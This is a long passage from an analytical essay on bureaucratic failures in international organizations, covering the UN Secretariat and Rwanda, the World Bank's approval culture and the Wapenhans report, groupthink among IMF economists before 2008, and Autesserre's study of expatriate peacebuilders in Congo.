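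But the Secretariat did not put the question to the full Council, so nobody can be sure how it would have answered in January or February. An official who wanted to act but expected a refusal could still have passed on the warning and left the Council responsible for refusing. In April, Nigeria proposed a stronger mission six days before the Secretariat offered that option. Several members later said the Secretariat had given them poor information, and some non-permanent members learned from non-governmental organizations that the killing was genocide. Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility* places part of the blame on UN staff for failing to give the Council adequate information and guidance.

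Anticipated refusal explains the small size of the original force well, since the Secretariat cut Dallaire's estimate for that reason. It explains less convincingly why the Secretariat kept quiet about the warning. Annan's memoir gives a reason closer to Barnett's. In War on the Rocks' *Beyond 'Do Something'*, the political scientist Anjali Dayal quotes his recollection that the proposed raid had "the ingredients of a disaster" like the one in Mogadishu. Annan wrote this long afterwards, but it agrees with the wording of the January cable. The two explanations also overlap, because officials who had watched governments turn against peacekeeping after Somalia could easily see caution as a duty to the UN.

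An instruction from 9 April is harder for Barnett to explain. Headquarters told Dallaire to make every effort to stay impartial and within his mandate, but allowed him to go further if this was essential for evacuating foreign nationals. He still could not take part in combat except in self-defence. The inquiry records no similar permission to help Rwandans at that stage. If protecting the rules had been the highest moral duty, it should have applied to both groups. Barnett could reply that helping Western governments rescue their citizens posed little danger to the UN's reputation. But that would mean officials cared more about reputation than about the rules, and specifically about the UN's reputation with powerful states.

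The Secretariat may also not have had a single culture. Herman Salton's *Dangerous Diplomacy* (2017) draws on the diaries and private papers of Marrack Goulding, one of the UN's two heads of political affairs during the crisis. Salton finds that the political and peacekeeping departments clashed over resources, the nature of peacekeeping and the political limits of the Secretary-General's role. They failed to coordinate on reconnaissance, intelligence and crisis management.

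Details in the UN inquiry's report fit this account. Both heads of political affairs said they did not see Dallaire's cable when it arrived. The departments that followed Rwanda every day did not normally attend the Council's private consultations, where a personal representative of Boutros-Ghali spoke instead. This resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy at NASA, so some of the Secretariat's silence may have been due to its divisions and procedures. It does not explain why Annan and Riza, who had read the cable, did not brief Boutros-Ghali about it.

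### What could intervention have achieved?

Inaction would be easier to defend if intervention had been unlikely to work. *Rwanda in Retrospect* (2000), by the political scientist Alan Kuperman, makes the best-known case that it would have had limited success. Kuperman argued that the American government could not have known that a nationwide genocide was under way until about 20 April. He estimated that even the largest feasible intervention ordered then would have saved about 125,000 of the roughly 500,000 Tutsi who died, because the killing was so fast and airlifting troops to central Africa so slow. A much smaller intervention, relying mainly on air power, might have saved about 75,000. He thought that reinforcing UNAMIR before the genocide would have been more effective.

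These estimates depend heavily on the starting date. Boutros-Ghali's figure of 200,000 dead by 29 April implies more than 60,000 deaths a week, so an earlier decision could have made a large difference. On 8 April, UNAMIR had reported a deliberate campaign of terror, but its information came mostly from Kigali and did not establish that the killing was nationwide.

Kuperman was also estimating the effect of sending a new American force, but UNAMIR was already in Rwanda, and several governments had flown in troops to evacuate foreigners. Dayal thinks intervention would have been comparatively straightforward, because Rwanda is small and most of the killers used machetes. According to testimony, even unarmed peacekeepers sometimes deterred the killers. The inquiry concluded that a force of 2,500 should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. But UNAMIR was in no condition to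 do so. On 8 April most of its units had only enough drinking water for a day or two, and within days its Bangladeshi contingent had stopped obeying orders from the mission's headquarters.

The peacekeepers could still protect some people where they were stationed. The massacre at the École Technique happened after the Belgians left. On 19 April Dallaire reported that people sheltering at a Kigali hotel and other sites were in danger of massacre but had survived the week while UNAMIR was present.

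Kuperman's figures make it unlikely that a decision on 20 April could have prevented most of the deaths, but even his lowest figure implies that it could have saved tens of thousands of lives. The figures also cannot explain what officials decided at the time. The inquiry found that the Secretariat had instinctively doubted that the UN could respond effectively and had not actively investigated what a stronger force might do.

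## Lending targets and the approval culture at the World Bank

Critics have complained that World Bank staff approve too many projects too readily, whereas UN officials held back in Rwanda partly because they feared a failure. The Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads, schools and irrigation, and they have to repay the loans whether or not the projects work. A bad project can therefore cost the borrower a great deal while costing the Bank very little money.

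### From appraisal to evaluation

Each project has a manager on the Bank's staff. Limodio describes the typical manager as responsible for designing and supervising projects in several sectors. The manager first develops an idea with the borrowing government. A team then appraises the project, judging whether it is sound and worth its cost. Next, the manager negotiates terms with the government and prepares the documents for the Board, whose Executive Directors represent the member states. Once the Board approves the loan, the government carries out the project while the Bank supervises and pays out the money in stages (disbursement). At the end, staff rate the result and the Bank's evaluators check the rating.

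In one sample of projects that the Bank examined in 1992, the work before approval took an average of 795 days and the supervision afterwards took about 2,276 days, or more than six years. Managers usually change posts every three to five years, so the manager who took a loan to the Board has often left before anyone can judge the result.

Getting a project approved can also matter more for a career than how the project performs. The political scientist Ryan Briggs surveyed the Bank's project managers, and about half of the 115 who responded thought that project ratings mattered only slightly or not at all for their careers. About a quarter thought they mattered a lot.

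### How appraisal becomes advocacy

In an approval culture, staff judge success mainly by whether new loans are approved and pay less attention to what the loans achieve. This can distort appraisals even when everyone involved is honest.

The manager first promises a date for taking the project to the Board. Any delay then disappoints the government and disrupts the lending plans of the manager's superiors. The same manager leads the appraisal, which is supposed to find the project's weaknesses, and so has a strong reason not to find serious ones.

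Much of the appraisal depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet. Economists summarize them in a rate of return, which is the interest rate *r* at which the project's benefits (*B*) and costs (*C*) balance over its life:

Σ (*B*ₜ − *C*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ = 0

Suppose an irrigation scheme costs $100 million and the Bank wants a return of at least 10 percent. If the scheme brings farmers $15 million a year for 20 years, the return is about 14 percent and the scheme passes. If it brings $11 million a year, the return is about 9 percent and it fails. An appraiser can raise the estimate from $11 million to $15 million just by assuming that farmers will use the water quickly, crop prices will hold and the ministry will maintain the canals.

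Colleagues who review the appraisal could correct this, but they may make the project worse. Peter Richardson, a Bank official, described this problem in an April 1992 memo, "Culture vs. Simplicity", filed with background studies in the World Bank's archive folder *EXC* (1992). He thought the Bank had a "show off" culture because so much of life at headquarters revolved around written reports. Reviewers often asked why a project left out some issue, such as the environment or the position of women, but seldom complained that it was too complicated, so managers added components to satisfy them. Richardson compared the report to an architect's model, which can become more impressive with every addition until the borrower can't build what it depicts.

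After approval, a project competes with new loans for staff time. In September 1992 the head of the Bank's East Asia region, Gautam Kaji, called supervision "a residual task, fitted in among other missions". The share of staff time on a project that came after appraisal had fallen from two-thirds a decade earlier to less than half. Kaji's memo is in another archive folder, the World Bank's *EXC* (1992), which contains comments on a draft report about the Bank's failing projects.

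A project in Yemen shows how little the remaining supervision could mean. In 1985 the Bank approved a $10 million credit for agriculture in Al-Jawf. By early 1992 the government had drawn 18 percent of the money, when it should have drawn 99 percent. On the supervision form, the project received the worst overall rating, 4, but the best rating, 1, for compliance with its legal conditions. Those conditions mainly concerned audits, progress reports and a monitoring unit. The manager agreed that they were more or less "boiler plate" and had no bearing on whether the project worked. Prem Garg, an official who came across the form, asked whether the Bank's loan agreements had become "banal and toothless". The government had met the formal conditions of a failing project, which is close to what Barnett and Finnemore call the irrationality of rationalization.

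### The Wapenhans report

Garg and Richardson belonged to a task force led by Willi Wapenhans, a vice president of the Bank. Lewis Preston, the Bank's new president, had set it up in February 1992 to get a frank assessment of the projects under way. According to Global Policy Forum, the task force reviewed about 1,800 current projects in 113 countries, for which the Bank had lent $138 billion. It used evaluators' ratings and other data on quality, and consulted staff and borrowers.

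The share of World Bank projects with major problems rose from 11 percent in fiscal year 1981 to 20 percent in fiscal year 1991, and was about 30 percent among projects in their fourth or fifth year. *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, says the task force behind the report blamed much of this on over-optimistic approvals, an "approval culture" and too little attention to risk. The task force also found a bias towards complex projects with many components and several lenders.

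Multinational Monitor (1994), a campaigning magazine, quotes the report's finding of a "systematic and growing bias" towards optimistic rates of return at appraisal. Staff told the task force that they saw appraisals as marketing. The magazine also claimed that more than a third of the Bank's $140 billion in projects were failing, but it seems to have confused two measures. The 20 percent figure refers to projects still under way. Global Policy Forum reports that evaluators judged 37.5 percent of the projects completed in 1991 to be failures, up from 15 percent in 1981, but that covers only one year's completions. Wapenhans told Preston that there was "no cause for alarm", although performance was weakening and the Bank needed to act early.

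Economic distress was another explanation, alongside the approval culture. Much of Latin America and Africa had debt crises in the 1980s, and a government that runs out of money can't pay its share of a project or maintain what it has built. The report discussed this effect, and a memo in the World Bank's *Portfolio Management* (1992) shows that officials were still trying to be more precise about it in December 1992. In the task force's figures, 71 percent of completed projects in the poorest group of countries had satisfactory results, compared with 80 percent in the richest group of borrowers.

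Richardson thought the Bank's own choices mattered more than the economic crises of the decade. On the task force's estimates, one extra percentage point of economic growth per person raised a project's chance of a satisfactory result by 2 percent, while having more than one outside co-lender lowered it by 8 percent. But growth can change by much more than one point. If the estimate holds for larger changes, a fall from 2 percent growth to a 2 percent contraction lowers the chance by as much as having several co-lenders does. So these figures cannot show that complexity did more damage than the crises.

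Some managers disputed the diagnosis. Kaji did not believe the task force's claim that resources were broadly adequate, and argued that the Bank had too few experienced technical staff. If he was right, some supervision was poor because staff were overstretched, and changing attitudes alone would not have fixed it. But managers also decided how to divide staff between new and existing loans, so the preference for new lending may have partly caused the shortage.

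### Did the rush to lend lower quality?

The Board's audit committee asked whether "pressure to lend" was harming projects. The task force tested this with data that one of its members, Michel Pommier, assembled on 1,478 completed projects. The Board had approved 44 percent of them between April and June, the last quarter of the Bank's fiscal year. If staff were pushing weak projects through to meet annual targets, the projects approved in that quarter should have turned out worse than the rest.

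| Month of Board approval | Projects | Satisfactory results |
|---|---|---|
| April to June (end of fiscal year) | 651 | 77% |
| December and March (ends of quarters) | 326 | 70% |
| October, November, January and February | 307 | 74% |
| July to September | 194 | 72% |

Projects approved in the last quarter of the year turned out better than those approved earlier. If timing made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 50 times. Approvals also surged in December and March, and projects approved in those months had worse results than those approved in the months around them, but chance could easily explain that difference. Successful projects had also taken less time to prepare than unsuccessful ones, an average of 771 days compared with 864. The draft note on these findings in the World Bank archive concludes that some time pressure "does not appear unhealthy".

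These results count against the simple claim that deadlines ruin projects, but they don't show that hurrying is harmless. Nobody assigned projects to fast or slow preparation at random, and Pommier's comparison of months did not adjust for country or type of project. A good project with a committed government behind it will often go through quickly, and according to the note itself, borrowers' commitment might explain the good results.

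The test also measured only time pressure. Under an approval culture, staff may spend two unhurried years preparing a project they should have dropped. A footnote mentions this problem, citing the Bank's lending to Tanzania in the 1970s, when conditions there gave projects little chance of success. It excludes such cases because the pressure did not leave staff short of time.

Pommier also found that staff did not neglect supervision in months when they were busy with new loans. Across 72 months, time spent on the two activities rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.76. This rules out only a month-to-month trade-off, so Kaji could still be right in complaining that supervision had lost ground to new lending over ten years.

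### Does supervision help?

In the task force's tables, staff spent an average of 103 weeks supervising each unsatisfactory project and 80 weeks supervising each satisfactory one. The most likely reason is that troubled projects attract more attention, not that supervision makes projects worse. The number of weeks is therefore weak evidence of whether supervision works.

Researchers have had more success by comparing managers. Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay (2013), in *Good countries or good projects?*, analyzed more than 6,000 Bank projects that evaluators had rated between 1983 and 2011. Results varied much more between projects in the same country than between countries. The quality of a project's manager was significantly related to its outcome, and differences between managers mattered about as much as all differences between countries combined. A later paper with the same title covers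 3,821 World Bank projects and 1,342 from the Asian Development Bank. Country characteristics explained only 10 to 25 percent of the variation in outcomes, and a manager's record on other projects was a strong predictor.

More direct evidence on supervision comes from ratings of how well governments met their obligations in projects evaluated between 1986 and 2020. Governments received higher ratings when the Bank's manager had a record of good supervision or had worked in the country before. This was true of loans for investments such as roads and schools, but the manager's record made no clear difference in loans that supported changes in government policy.

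This evidence is also limited because the Bank does not assign managers at random, so a good record may partly reflect easy assignments. The manager listed in the data is the one in charge at the end of a project, who is usually not the one who appraised it. Still, the pattern also appears in comparisons of managers who have worked in more than one country, so it is unlikely that managers with good records simply worked in countries where projects tend to succeed.

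The managers in these studies worked under much the same rules and incentives, yet their results differed widely. A shared approval culture might lower the average quality of projects, but it cannot explain why one manager's projects do so much better than another's.

### Who wants the volume?

Preston accepted the report's criticism of the staff, but in his covering memo to the Board's audit committee, held in the World Bank archive, he attributed the emphasis on lending to the Executive Directors, the borrowers and the international community as well as to managers and staff. Richardson wanted the report itself to give senior managers a way to tell the Board that "they too must change".

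Finance ministers like new loans, and donor governments like to announce large totals. A Bank president who lent much less in order to lend better would have disappointed both. This outside pressure is a serious objection to calling the Bank's emphasis on lending volume a pathology in Barnett and Finnemore's sense, which requires that the cause lie in the organization's own culture.

Outside demand for volume can account for the pressure to lend, but the staff's habits help explain why they responded with over-optimistic, over-complicated projects. Neither borrowers nor shareholders gain from inflated rates of return, since borrowers have to repay the loans and shareholders can't tell which projects deserve their money. Some borrowers complained to the task force that the quality of the Bank's appraisals was declining. Preston wrote that borrowers also saw the Bank's priorities as "driven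 by our concerns rather than their realities".

The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson used the term "organized hypocrisy" to describe how an organization facing incompatible demands can satisfy some with words and formal decisions and others with actions. No individual has to be insincere. One department may write a sincere environmental policy while another, which answers to different people, keeps approving dams.

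In *Hypocrisy Trap* (2008), Catherine Weaver applied this idea to the Bank. Donor governments and campaigners wanted it to take up causes such as good governance and fighting corruption, but its staff culture favoured economic analysis, apparent neutrality and approving loans. The Bank adopted the new goals in its speeches and strategies faster than it changed its operations. Weaver calls this a trap because the gap helps the Bank keep the support of groups that want different things, but damages its reputation when somebody exposes it. Managers then promise another reform, which can open a new gap.

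Some of the evidence fits Weaver's account, which predicts that the Bank will use assessments to answer its critics while lending as before. The Environmental Defense Fund's *CSIS Study Critical Of World Bank, Other Development Banks* cites two internal studies which found that the Bank's environmental and poverty assessments had little influence on project design. But the same gap between assessments and projects would appear if staff were sincerely trying to change and doing it slowly or badly. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to show that the gap lasts because it is useful to the Bank, for instance by showing that managers stop enforcing a reform once outside criticism dies down.

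### What the reforms changed

The Bank published its response in *Getting Results* (1993), a booklet with an action plan. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank and its evaluators began to rate each project's "quality at entry" (how well staff had prepared it) and the quality of supervision. The Board created a committee on development effectiveness. The Bank also tied its plans for each country more closely to the condition of existing projects there, and for some years an influential group within the Bank checked quality during a project's life.

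Changing the incentives proved harder. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that a later reorganization gave more power to country managers, who were under the most pressure to approve loans quickly. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank gets failing grade on 'results'* (2005) described a review that called the Bank's efforts on culture and incentives "lacking or, at best, weak". Both groups campaign against Bank policies, but the Bank's own evaluators later agreed with part of their criticism. Thirty years after the Wapenhans report, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group wrote that the Bank was still under pressure to lend and disburse, and that staff still made their careers by taking projects to the Board.

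Yet the evaluators' 2021 report on results also found that project ratings were high and improving. One explanation is that the new controls caught weak projects even though staff still wanted to get loans approved. If so, an organization can reduce the harm from its culture without changing the culture much. Another explanation is that staff learned to set targets they could meet. Staff write the first evaluation of their own projects, and the independent evaluators, who check every one, change the ratings in only about a fifth of cases. The evaluators warn that the ratings show little about whether a country's schools or incomes have improved, and that staff sometimes treat reporting results as a box-ticking exercise.

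Ajay Banga, who became president in 2023, has tried to shorten the average time to approve a project from about 19 months to 12. The Bank also now has an outcomes department, which is meant to direct attention to what its lending achieves. The faster projects in the task force's data did better, which is some reassurance, but they may have been fast because they were good, so speeding up every project may not have the same effect. If the new loans take as long to carry out as those in the 1992 sample, most will not get final ratings until after 2030.

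## When the staff share one profession

The World Bank employs engineers, agronomists and education specialists as well as economists, while the IMF relies mainly on macroeconomists, who study how whole economies behave. Barnett and Finnemore see such concentration as a cause of insulation, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The IMF is a good place to test this idea because researchers have traced where many of its economists studied, and its own evaluators have asked whether the staff's uniformity was one reason it missed the 2008 financial crisis.

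Professional homogeneity is the degree to which staff share the same training, and with it the same methods, standards of evidence and idea of a good answer. It differs from sameness of nationality, class or gender. An office could employ equal numbers of men and women from sixty countries and still be professionally homogeneous if they all had doctorates in economics from similar universities. But the two can be connected, because a narrow professional requirement also shrinks the pool of candidates in other ways. The IMF (2024) reports that the member states' representatives on its Executive Board thought the staff's similar educational and professional backgrounds might be a root cause of the overall lack of diversity.

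### How training could affect policy

Shared training can affect policy through selection, because an organization that recruits from one profession hires people who already agree on many things. It can also reinforce socialization on the job, as newcomers learn from like-minded colleagues which conclusions get a paper through review and which hold back a career.

A shared model can influence even people who disagree with its assumptions. Before 2008, the IMF's main model for policy discussions represented money and asset markets only crudely. An economist who privately distrusted the banks could use it and still get a forecast in which banks played almost no part.

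Hiring different people is the remedy only if the problem is that the organization selects people who already think alike. If people learn to conform after they arrive, protecting dissenters would help more. If the model they use is at fault, the existing staff may only need a better one.

### The case of capital controls

Capital controls are limits on moving money across a country's borders, such as a tax on foreigners' purchases of bonds. The IMF has always officially accepted a government's right to use them. In *Capital ideas* (2010), the political scientist Jeffrey Chwieroth points out that the formal rules have not changed significantly since 1945, yet in the 1980s and 1990s the staff came to regard controls as heresy. Critics accused the IMF of helping to cause the emerging-market crises of the late 1990s by pressing governments to remove controls indiscriminately.

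*Normative change from within* (Chwieroth 2008) argues that IMF staff began to promote the removal of capital controls in the mid-1980s without active encouragement from management or member states. This challenges the usual explanation, which is pressure from Wall Street and the US Treasury. If the paper is right, the staff were not simply carrying out instructions, though they may have met little resistance because the policy suited the most powerful members.

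Economists in the borrowing governments may also have mattered. Chwieroth (2007), in *Neoliberal Economists and Capital Account Liberalization in Emerging Markets*, recorded the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers and studied 29 countries between 1977 and 1999. Chwieroth argues that a coherent team of neoliberal economists, who favour free markets and a limited role for the state, was critical to decisions to free capital flows. However, a government that has already decided to remove capital controls may appoint such economists to carry out the decision or to reassure investors. Chwieroth's analysis takes account of the reasons for appointments, which reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it.

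The IMF's staff eventually moved away from the belief. Breen, in *The IMF, Financial Regulation, and Capital Controls*, attributes the gradual change in the IMF's position to new economic theory, changing world conditions, disagreements among member states and differences of opinion among the staff. So a profession can correct a belief its members share, though in this case it did so slowly.

### Larger loans for like-minded governments

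Chwieroth has also measured how shared training affects the size of loans. *The silent revolution* (2012) compares 143 IMF loans to 29 countries between 1975 and 1998, each expressed as a percentage of the borrower's quota, the amount a country contributes to the IMF's resources, which also determines how much it can normally borrow. Chwieroth used old IMF telephone directories to identify 287 staff members in the regional departments, which design the loans, and recorded which of them had a master's degree or doctorate from an American or British economics department. Chwieroth did the same for 1,173 heads of government, finance ministers and central bank governors from 44 developing countries.

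Loans were larger when both the IMF staff and the borrower's officials had American training. When few of the staff had it, borrowers with American-trained officials received smaller loans. This suggests that competence alone doesn't explain the larger loans, because it should have helped American-trained ministers in every department.

Chwieroth illustrated the size of the effect with Indonesia in 1997, when two-thirds of the country's officials in the data and 65 percent of the relevant IMF department had the training. With everything else at its average, the statistical model predicted a loan of 260 percent of quota. When Chwieroth instead assumed that American banks had as much money at stake as they did in Mexico in 1995, the prediction was 675 percent. An extreme American financial interest therefore mattered much more than a close professional match. But adding roughly one like-minded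 official to the borrower's team had more effect than a typical increase in the American banks' exposure, as long as enough of the IMF staff shared the training.

These predictions come from only 100 loans, because the data on American banks start in 1983. Both sides had high proportions of such economists in just 25 cases, and in eight of those the United States also had an unusually strong financial or geopolitical interest by Chwieroth's measures. The measure of training is also rough, because it counts an economist with a doctorate from Paris as an outsider. The results therefore concern one school within economics rather than the whole profession.

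The political scientist Stephen Nelson reached a similar conclusion. *Playing Favorites* (2014) argues that IMF lending is systematically biased, and that the bias depends largely on how closely the beliefs of the borrower's policymakers match those of IMF officials. A chapter of the same name in Nelson's later book covers nearly 500 programs from the 1980s and 1990s, examining how much the IMF lent, how many conditions it imposed and how strictly it enforced them. The book's last chapter, *Implications, Extensions, and Speculations*, offers preliminary evidence that the favouritism continued after 2008. Nelson had to infer policymakers' beliefs from indirect indicators and assumed that the IMF's own outlook stayed the same. Chwieroth's comparison doesn't need that assumption, because it uses differences between IMF departments and over time.

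The IMF's staff could favour an ally within a government, as they did in Chile. In 1983 and 1984 the Chilean government raised tariffs and tried to stimulate the economy, policies the IMF opposed. The staff suspended formal loan talks and bypassed the finance minister, holding informal discussions with Hernán Büchi, the head of banking supervision, who had studied economics at Columbia University. Those discussions became the basis for a $750 million program after Büchi became finance minister in 1985.

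This kind of favouritism can be sensible. The staff had learned that programs tended to fail without officials who believed in them, so a larger loan to a like-minded government might have had a better chance of success. The two researchers measured how the IMF treated borrowers, not how the loans turned out, so their results cannot show whether it did. Chwieroth cites research suggesting that the staff were too optimistic about their allies' ability to overcome opposition at home.

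### Missing the 2008 crisis

The IMF regularly reviews its members' economies and is supposed to warn them of danger. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office examined why the IMF had given no clear warning of the financial crisis. The office's report described the staff as "a cohesive group of macroeconomists" who thought that market discipline and self-regulation would keep financial institutions out of serious trouble, and that crises were unlikely in rich countries.

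The evaluators called this groupthink, by which they meant that a group of similar people fails to question its basic premises. The term can also mean that members suppress their doubts, as in the popular explanation of the Challenger disaster. The evaluators found signs of both problems.

IMF staff ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth, household finances and risky investments. Iceland's banks, for example, grew from about 100 percent of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000 percent. In their 2007 report, the staff noted the banks' size but worried more about an overheating economy, and called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable". Since they reported the banks' size themselves, they seem to have failed to see the danger in it. But several senior staff members said that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", which suggests that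 others saw problems and kept quiet.

In a separate survey, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office asked staff about the IMF's research. Sixty-two percent said they had somewhat or very frequently felt that their conclusions had to be aligned with the IMF's views. Forty-three percent thought that the research left no room for alternative perspectives and followed policy prescriptions set in advance, but in the Research Department only 25 percent thought so. Government officials outside the IMF were about as critical as the staff overall, with 45 percent seeing no room for alternatives. If training in academic economics closed people's minds, the complaint should arguably have been most common in the Research Department, though people who share assumptions may not notice that these limit them.

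In October 2009, one of the IMF regional departments covering the countries hit hardest by the crisis surveyed its staff. Just under half felt that managers listened to and considered their ideas, and only a fifth thought that country teams learned enough from one another, according to the Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff*. The staff answered after the failure had become obvious, which may have made them more critical.

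The 2011 report also raised the possibility of "intellectual capture", in which staff defer to the expertise of the authorities they are supposed to assess. The research survey gives this some support. In it, 52 percent of the IMF's staff rated the US Federal Reserve's research above the IMF's, and only 8 percent rated it below. The staff may have been right, but such respect would have made it harder to tell the Federal Reserve that it had misjudged the American financial system. A shared profession probably strengthens this deference, because both sides judge quality by the same standards and so agree about who ranks higher.

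### Was the shared training to blame?

The same economists did much better in poorer countries. From 2001 the IMF ran a Vulnerability Exercise to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. Using data from September 2007, it rated as vulnerable every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF program. Training in macroeconomics evidently did not prevent staff from seeing a crisis coming where they expected one. Some senior staff and Board members suggested including rich countries as early as 2003, but the IMF did not do so until 2009. Some senior staff told the evaluators that informing those governments would have been uncomfortable. When staff later applied a new version of the method to data from 2006, it flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland, though its designers had the benefit of hindsight.

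Several of those who warned of trouble were economists too. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, argued in 2005 that bankers' pay and new financial products were making the system riskier and that lending between banks could freeze. Robert Shiller and Nouriel Roubini, who worked outside the IMF, warned of a housing collapse. In their formal reply to the evaluation, IMF staff (2011) argued that they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in the United States and the United Kingdom but had misjudged how much these mattered to the whole system.

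The major shareholders shared the staff's views. The evaluators found that the staff essentially agreed with the American and British authorities that the two countries' financial systems were sound, and that the United States did not overtly press the staff to change their findings. Some other large countries insisted on softer wording. The evaluators concluded that political constraints were not a major factor, except possibly for self-censorship. Self-censorship could have mattered a great deal, however, since many staff believed there were limits to how far they could criticize the biggest shareholders. It is also hard to say what a more varied staff would have done, because they would have faced the same confident central banks.

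Shared training probably contributed, mainly because the staff had learned a model that included hardly any banks and belonged to a profession whose leading institutions were reassuring. But it does not explain why the IMF scrutinized Latvia more strictly than the United States.

A fair test must include the benefits of shared training. It gives staff a high level of technical skill, which most of the government officials interviewed by the evaluators respected. It speeds up work, because staff can debate figures with each other and with finance ministries without first agreeing on a method. Like-minded government officials can also challenge the staff. Chwieroth notes that as more governments appointed well-trained economists, the IMF's staff lost some of their ability to impose their views.

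A common professional standard can also help staff resist governments, though not always. In 1988 Argentina wanted a loan for a program that the staff considered unsound, and the US Treasury Secretary appealed directly to the IMF to support it. The IMF refused, although it had given way to similar American pressure over Argentina a few years earlier.

### Do mixed staffs perform better?

In Chwieroth's IMF data, the advantage for American- and British-trained ministers disappeared in departments where few of the staff shared their training. Mixing staff therefore seems to reduce one kind of favouritism, but the study does not show that the mixed departments made better loans. The best test would compare how well the advice of mixed and uniform teams turned out in similar countries.

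Before 2008 the IMF also employed financial specialists alongside its macroeconomists, but this did little good. The evaluators found that the macroeconomists undervalued the specialists and that teams visiting the largest financial centres did not always include the most experienced ones. Some of the risks appeared in the IMF's own *Global Financial Stability Report*, but almost half of the survey respondents in the regional departments seldom or never used it. People from a second profession are unlikely to change the advice if they have lower status and work in a different department.

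Lang (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, argues that individual officials have ideological biases that materially affect their decisions. If so, staff who share a culture are less uniform than they look from outside. Recruiting people with a wider range of views could then make a country's treatment depend even more on which official handles its case, unless officials with different views have to decide together.

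### Recruitment and dissent in 2025 and 2026

The 2011 evaluation recommended hiring more financial experts, people who had worked in markets, and economists with policymaking experience. The IMF recruited some financial experts but, according to a later report by its Independent Evaluation Office, it also retrained and rotated the macroeconomists it already had. This may improve the model they share, but the same economists would still be using it.

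The main entry route for young economists has changed little. The IMF's *Economist Program 2026* offers three years of work and training and aims to build the IMF's "future leaders". Applicants had to have finished a doctorate recently or expect to finish one within about a year of joining, according to the listings site Opportunities for Africans. The IMF had earlier decided not to pursue two changes to its doctorate requirements that a working group on diversity had recommended. The Executive Board has since encouraged the IMF to seek people with more varied education and practical experience.

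There is less evidence about dissent. Reuters' *One in five IMF staff say they were ‘unduly influenced’* (2022) reported an internal survey in which nearly 20 percent of staff said supervisors had unduly influenced their work. Devex's *Staffers complain of 'undue influence' as IMF pledges safeguards* quotes a senior IMF director, Ceyla Pazarbasioglu, who replied that real cases were rare and that staff sometimes mistook ordinary debate between departments for undue influence. The survey figure is much lower than the 62 percent in the earlier survey, but the questions differed, so it does not show that dissent has become easier.

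A more recent evaluation found a familiar problem in the IMF's advice on taxes and public spending. The Bretton Woods Project's *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) reports that staff did not consider that budget cuts falling mainly on poor households could provoke a political backlash, although the IMF's own researchers had warned of this. The Bretton Woods Project campaigns against many IMF policies, but here it was quoting the IMF's evaluators. The economists who did the research had evidently seen the danger, so a shared profession had not hidden it in this case, but their warning did not make it into the advice that governments received.

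## How expatriate peacebuilders become cut off from the places they work in

Unlike the IMF's economists, who shared a profession, the foreigners who try to build peace after civil wars include soldiers, diplomats, lawyers and doctors. They come from dozens of countries and work for governments, charities and the UN. Yet Autesserre (2014) argues in *Peaceland* that they develop the same blind spots because they live and work in the same way.

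This difference affects the remedy. An anthropologist who joined the IMF might question assumptions that its economists had never noticed. But an anthropologist who joined a peacekeeping mission for two years, lived in a guarded compound and spent every evening with other foreigners could end up knowing as little about the nearby villages as the rest of the mission.

### Studying the peacebuilders

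Séverine Autesserre, a political scientist at Barnard College in New York, developed the argument in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had the largest and most expensive UN peacekeeping mission in the world. In her first book, *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010), she asked why foreign peacebuilders did so little about the local disputes behind much of the violence there. An earlier article, *Hobbes and the Congo* (2009), focuses on the transition from 2003 to 2006, between the official end of the war and the elections. Between 2001 and 2007 she observed peacebuilders at work in several parts of the country and read confidential papers. She also interviewed more than 330 people in the Congo, France, Belgium and the United States, including foreign officials, Congolese politicians and soldiers, and victims of violence.

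For *Peaceland* she extended the research to conflict zones around the world. According to The Global Observatory, she interviewed hundreds of UN officials, aid workers and local staff about their work routines, security procedures and social habits. Observation suits this subject because people rarely mention habits they take for granted. But most of her Congo interviewees wanted to stay anonymous, so other researchers can't easily check what they said. In one article she partly makes up for this by using only observations that at least five sources had confirmed.

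### How everyday habits keep information out

Many peacebuilders hold a series of short postings in different countries. In the Congo, diplomats and UN officials moved on every couple of years, which left them little time to learn who owned what and who had fought whom. Autesserre found that many newcomers treated the Congo as if it were the previous country they had worked in. Barnett and Finnemore would call this bureaucratic universalism.

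Frequent moves are practical only if employers value skills that staff can take with them. Peacebuilding organizations therefore tend to rank thematic expertise, such as knowing how to run an election, above knowledge of a particular country. Foreign officials in the Congo saw elections as a technical job that they could bring in specialists to do. Neither the UN mission nor the embassies had a unit for local peacebuilding, and their staff had no training in analysing village conflicts. If a report about a disputed chieftaincy reached headquarters, there might be nobody there who could interpret it.

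A popular theme can also draw attention away from other problems. From 2008, foreign organizations concentrated on sexual violence in eastern Congo. Bakke (2014), in a review of *Peaceland*, accepts that this brought victims vital medical care. But the focus also diverted money from work on other forms of violence and gave armed groups a reason to use rape to get attention.

Security rules that keep staff in compounds limit whom they meet. Distance can have the same effect without such rules. Almost all the diplomats and UN managers in the Congo lived in the capital, Kinshasa, which was mostly peaceful and on the other side of the country from the worst fighting. They usually left the city no more than three times a year. In May 2004 fighting broke out in the eastern province of South Kivu. The mission had received warnings, and an internal UN inquiry partly blamed the Kinshasa staff's tendency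 to dismiss field reports as alarmist.

When foreigners socialize mainly with one another, an opinion can seem well supported just because everyone repeats it. In mid-2003 a visiting donor told aid workers in North Kivu province to stop thinking as if they were in a war. The aid workers found this ludicrous because heavy fighting had just resumed. Yet aid organizations gradually adopted the label "post-conflict" too. Autesserre attributes this partly to meetings, emails, parties and drinks after work. Money also mattered, since donors had started paying for development projects suited to a country at peace.

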